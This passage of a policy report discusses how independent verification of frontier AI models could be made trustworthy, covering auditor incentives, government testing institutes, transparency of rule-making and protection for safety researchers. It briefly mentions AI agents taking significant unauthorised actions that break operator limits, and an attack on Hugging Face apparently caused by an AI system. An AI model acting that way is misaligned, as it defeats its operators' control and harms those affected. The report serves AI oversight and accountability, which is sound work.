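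AI Frontiers would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to assess the danger accurately even if nobody checks its report. But insurers also compete for customers, and they have almost no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. An insurer's losses are also limited to what its policies cover and what it owns, while the worst accidents could cost far more.

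The formula treats a false report as a deliberate lie, but most pressure on verifiers is probably subtler, like METR's concern about future access when it investigated OpenAI. A verifier that depends on repeat business could settle many close questions in its client's favour without intending to deceive anyone.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

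The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward a friendly one.
- Independent engineers returned to some plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
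- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that about 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that about 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

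The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ from one another) compared with plants under the old system. This was a modest fall on average, but the heaviest polluters accounted for most of it. This matters for AI because honest audits are of limited use if companies carry on as before.

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the changes, since plants in the new system got them together. Random assignment might have done little without the repeat measurements, or the other way round. But the results show that the old auditors could measure pollution well enough when they had a reason to, so much of the problem was their incentives rather than a lack of skill.

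### What would carry over to AI

In the American schemes, as in Gujarat, a company chooses and pays the organisation that judges it, so the incentive is very similar. AI developers get more public attention than factories, and a verifier caught lying about OpenAI would make headlines. But a developer has far more to gain from a favourable report than a textile plant does, and there are so few frontier developers that losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income.

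Repeating the measurements would be harder. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions and compare the reading with a legal limit, but AI has no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. If a second verifier reached a different conclusion, officials might be unable to tell whether the first had been dishonest, less skilful or unlucky in its choice of tests. This lowers *p* in the formula, because the first verifier can defend almost any result as a reasonable judgement.

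Officials could still check the work behind a report. The FRONTIER Act would make developers and verifiers keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years, and AB 1405 makes auditors keep theirs for ten. A reviewer could see whether the verifier ran the tests it described, gave the model enough attempts and reported any alarming results. Such a review would catch fraud and carelessness better than it would catch a poor choice of tests.

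Random assignment would face a shortage of candidates because evaluators are few and specialised. If only three could competently assess a model's knowledge of biological weapons, a lottery among thirty would usually pick one that couldn't. A lottery among the three would be fairer, but each might need weeks to learn how a company works, and every change of verifier would expose the developer's secrets to more people. The FRONTIER Act's rule on subcontracting could help, since a general verifier could hire a biology specialist for part of the work while remaining responsible for all of it.

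Central payment would be much easier to copy, because it doesn't require a large number of verifiers. Developers could pay into a public fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund could pay a fixed fee for each assessment. The FRONTIER Act already has officials collect fees from large developers, though only to cover the cost of registering them. A fund would not stop a developer from picking the verifier it expected to be most lenient, so by itself it would leave much of *B* in place. But the fund would let an evaluator that refuses developers' money carry out assessments.

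A partial lottery might be the most practical option. The developer could keep its regular verifier, which would know the company well, while officials randomly selected some assessments to be checked by a second verifier of their choosing. The FRONTIER Act would already let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. But it would also let the Under Secretary tell the developer to obtain that assessment, and the company could then choose both verifiers.

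## Government testing capacity and open rule-making procedures

Officials who re-check a private verifier's work need technical knowledge of their own, which a government can acquire by employing people who test frontier models. A legislator could then ask a public employee who had run a hacking test how long one takes, rather than asking the developer whose next model would have to pass it.

### The American centre and the British institute

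The United States and the United Kingdom both employ such testers, on very different scales.

| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About £66 million, before an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Staff | No permanent director, and recent departures | More than 100 technical staff, under an interim director |
| Power over developers | None | No direct regulatory powers |
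| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Tests before release, through cooperation with developers |
| Publications | Model assessments halted in 2026, but some guidance since | Technical papers, a trends report and free testing software |

According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the American centre receives about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual funding. The commitments METR raised in the six months to August 2026 would fund the American centre for seven years. The free computing METR used to review the Hugging Face incident was worth 4 per cent of the centre's annual budget.

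The British figures for yearly funding and staff come from the AI Security Institute itself. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the extra £120 million, which the government may spread over several years.

The American centre has good access on paper, having signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 that cover tests before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. METR needed such a version at OpenAI before it could analyse the hacking records properly. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's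 priorities.

But the centre's job is partly to help the companies it tests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes it as "industry’s primary point of contact" within the government. Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) argues that an office with this role and only voluntary agreements isn't independent of industry, however rigorous its tests are. The British institute similarly tests companies' models and supports their safety decisions.

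Government testers can still give officials ideas that would otherwise come from developers. On 16 October 2026 the American centre and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling accidents during AI training and testing. The practices drew partly on the centre's experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, though members of NIST's consortium also commented.

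The document defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions without instruction, compromising the limits their operator had set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this covers cases where the AI system is the cause of the incident rather than the target. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count, although it may have fallen outside SB 53's reporting rules. A Californian legislator who wanted to close that gap could start from the centre's definition instead of OpenAI's proposal.

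### Orders from the White House

In April 2026, days after the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, started work, the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since.

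In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to IAPS, a think tank. NIST is only one of several bodies the NSA must consult about the threshold.

The same month, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. Hindustan Times attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. The White House had already told the centre to take down its announcement of the May agreements.

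Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid complaints that they had disclosed very little about how they tested frontier models, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. It cited two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff. Their account fits an earlier report by The Information, summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser.

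The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it mentioned the new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science council, and promised continued American leadership. In June, a spokeswoman had said that the entire administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Neither statement explains why the assessments stopped.

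The Associated Press's description of a centre that "has stopped publishing its research" is slightly overstated, given the October guidance. That month the company Scale AI also published a chemistry test it had developed with the centre. But a legislator would need assessments of named models to check a developer's claims about its product. There may be a good reason to keep some assessments secret, since a report that ranked models by hacking ability could help criminals choose one. That would justify withholding details, but hardly every assessment.

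Developers do not seem to have caused the halt. OpenAI had talked to officials about preserving the centre's power, and it publicly asked for the centre to be given more resources and responsibilities. The available accounts suggest that officials who cared most about national security took control from the Commerce Department in a struggle within the administration. Developers could still benefit if unfavourable results stay secret.

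### The case for closeness

The Associated Press reports that some people think working near the president might make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

This argument is serious because nobody is required to act on the centre's findings. If its tests showed that a new model could hack into banks, a report to a distant part of the Commerce Department might go unread until after the release. The White House has already stopped or delayed frontier models, so a report that reached it in time could affect the release. A White House official could also argue for a larger budget for the centre.

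The British institute is some evidence in favour of moving American testing staff to the White House. It has the backing of the prime minister's office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. It is much better funded than the American centre and still publishes research, so closeness to a head of government doesn't have to stop a testing institute from publishing. But the British institute's budget and freedom to publish may both result from British ministers' interest in AI safety, in which case the move would not produce either.

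Keeping the centre's assessments secret is most dangerous when the president's staff want a particular result. The centre might find a serious weakness in a model whose developer the White House favours, or find nothing wrong with a model from a company it dislikes. Officials can ignore either finding without anyone else knowing if the centre reports only to them, but they have to explain themselves if it publishes its assessments. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worried that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, but secrecy would also let officials punish a company.

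### Why public testers are not enough

Even a well-funded institute tests only what developers let it test, and Executive Order 14409 did not change this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's review as voluntary, with 30 days for the government to examine a model before "trusted partners" outside government receive it. That is about 21 working days, roughly what AEF-1 recommends for a single evaluation. Congress could remove developers' option to decline by giving the centre a legal right of access, though the centre would need far more than $10 million to use that right fully.

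Governments also depend on developers for staff. The British institute's Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Staff also move from government to developers. Elizabeth Kelly of the American institute, for example, joined Anthropic. Hatheway writes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight to private companies, so a government that loses testers will find that most possible replacements work in industry.

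Some public bodies accept developers' products as well. The trade association techUK reports in *Budget Bytes* that Britain's new National AI Biosecurity Initiative will get £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits may cost the companies much less than their stated value. But an initiative that relied on the credits would have trouble replacing either company, and its staff might be slower to criticise the companies.

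Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if developers also evaluate themselves and hire outside evaluators. One possible role is to re-check a sample of the private evaluations. Government testers would need their own tests, with questions that developers had not seen, because a model can learn the answers to a widely circulated test.

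### Outside assessors for a classified test

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed two changes to the process under Executive Order 14409. It objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

One proposal would have the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do research for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They already have secure facilities and staff who can handle classified material. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

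The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud computing services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to authorise it. The extra step would take time and money, but the Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because the research centres already work for the Department of Defense.

The research centres would be much more independent of developers than of the government. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. A centre that hoped to keep its contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that the agency's test was flawed. The plan would therefore do more to catch technical errors than to prevent political interference.

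There are no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that can get early access to covered models, a group that includes companies running critical infrastructure. If one bank gets early access to a model that finds software flaws and a rival does not, the rival cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked the right contacts. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does. This would cost little and would not require the government to reveal anything about its classified tests.

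### Records of meetings and wording

Published meeting records give the public some information about who influenced a rule, which better government testing would not. NIST had released no records of its consortium's meetings by May 2026, so outsiders could not know whether evaluators had spoken or whether anyone had responded to them.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 offers an existing model for open procedures. It generally requires committees that advise federal agencies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep minutes, with exceptions for secret material. It does not cover a single company's phone call to an official. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the secret review of AI models with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which involve some combination of published criteria,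 public comment and reviewable records.

Because the Commission published its timetable for the European code of practice, campaigners could establish that developers had extra workshops with the chairs. Publication did not stop the workshops or reveal what the companies had said in them.

Keeping records of meetings takes staff time and may make people less frank. A developer would be unwise to describe an unrepaired security flaw in a public meeting. Officials could publish the date, subject and attendees within days of each meeting, and withhold sensitive details until the developer had fixed the flaw.

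Disclosing who proposed which text would serve the narrower purpose of tracing each change to whoever requested it. After SB 53 lost its audit clause, Senator Wiener's staff could not say who had made individual edits or why. If his office had kept a public list of the requests behind each amendment, readers could have seen whether the California Chamber of Commerce, the governor or somebody else had asked for that cut.

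Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, is a precedent. It required agencies to identify publicly the changes they made to draft rules at the suggestion of the White House office that reviews regulations. The requirement covered suggestions from within government, so an AI version would have to extend it to companies, evaluators and campaigners. This would add little clerical work. But a developer could avoid being named by asking a trade association or a friendly legislator to make the request, and a recorded request would not prove why the text changed.

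### Seats and paid time

Reserved seats would help evaluators influence meetings they might otherwise not attend. The board of FINRA, the brokers' regulator, uses reserved seats for a similar purpose. However, officials would have to choose who represents the public, and they could pick people who are unlikely to raise objections.

A seat also gives little influence if officials can ignore the person in it. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes a November 2023 workshop on plans for the American institute. NIST had proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro, who works at the research group Data & Society, asked that every working group address concerns such as discrimination. NIST did not take up the suggestion and turned the proposed group into one on safety and security. It did not have to explain its decision. Reserved seats would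 work better with a vote, or at least a right to a written answer.

Travel and working time are further obstacles to taking part. California's Public Utilities Commission has long compensated groups that represent customers when their work contributes substantially to its decisions. The utilities pay and can recover the cost through customers' bills. This helps small groups participate, but they must do the work before they know whether they will be paid.

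A similar scheme for AI standards need not be expensive. In the earlier example, an evaluator lent a standards committee one person for one day a week over two years, or 0.4 of a working year. If a full year of that person's time cost $250,000, an invented figure, the evaluator would need $100,000. Ten evaluators would need $1 million, which is a tenth of the American centre's annual budget but very little for the companies that sell frontier models. If those companies paid into a common fund, none of them could reward a particular evaluator for siding with it.

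### Conflicts of interest

An official who is about to join a developer may treat that developer leniently. US criminal law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. The law does not cover officials who only hope for an offer. California's AB 1405 leaves a similar gap for auditors, who may join a client soon after an audit.

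A waiting period of a year or two would cover more cases, but some experts would refuse to work for the government. One compromise is to apply the longest waiting periods to senior officials who decide on rules, and shorter ones to engineers who only run tests.

Clear rules could also protect experts who have worked for a developer. Some officials suspected that the former Anthropic researcher lost his job at the American centre because of politics. If the centre had published rules on what a new director had to sell, disclose or stay out of, the public could have judged whether he had a conflict of interest. The White House could still have dismissed him, but the rules would have made it harder to present a political motive as an ethical concern.

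### Public money for evaluation

Grants let evaluators work without relying on developers for fees or free computing. The British institute says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced 60 funded projects, with total funding of £27 million from the institute and its partners. That money pays for research on making models behave as intended, so it is a precedent for funding outside researchers rather than inspections.

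Hatheway wants governments and philanthropists to support a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits. The institutes would test models before and after release, publish their methods and results, and study privacy and the reliability of information as well as national security. She would pay for some of the expensive computing they need by redirecting existing technology subsidies. But funding would not give the institutes access to a developer's unreleased models, and ministers could threaten to end a grant as easily as a developer could end a contract. Grants that last several years and come from more than one funder would reduce that risk.

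The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors and assign them to audits, paid for by fees from companies that opt in. The paper argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so Congress should ensure that agencies can still oversee private auditors.

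The Gujarat experiment provides some evidence for the clearinghouse design because it combined random assignment with central payment, but the clearinghouse would also need to copy the experiment's repeat measurements. Making the fee voluntary weakens the design because developers have less reason to opt in if they have more to hide.

### Protection for outside researchers

Some researchers test models without an agreement with the developer, using the versions that anyone can buy. To find out whether a model's safeguards work, they may have to send it requests that its terms of use forbid. The developer could close their accounts or sue them, and a researcher at a small nonprofit may decide the risk is too great.

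In May 2022 the US Department of Justice partly protected computer security researchers by telling federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law over good-faith security research. This reduces the risk of prosecution, but companies can still sue researchers or cut off their access. The first draft of the European code went further in one respect, because it would have had developers promise not to retaliate against legitimate research on their models.

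Any such protection needs a definition of good faith, because a researcher checking whether a model will help make a biological weapon may type the same prompts as a terrorist. A law could require researchers to report dangerous findings privately, give the developer time to fix the model and keep harmful details out of their publications. It could also have them register beforehand, which would make them easier to tell from criminals but would let whoever ran the register exclude unwelcome critics.

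Legal protection would cost the public very little, but it applies only to models that researchers can already use. In the invented example, it would let an evaluator show a Senate committee that the safeguards on last year's model were easy to defeat, but it would not help the evaluator test next year's model.
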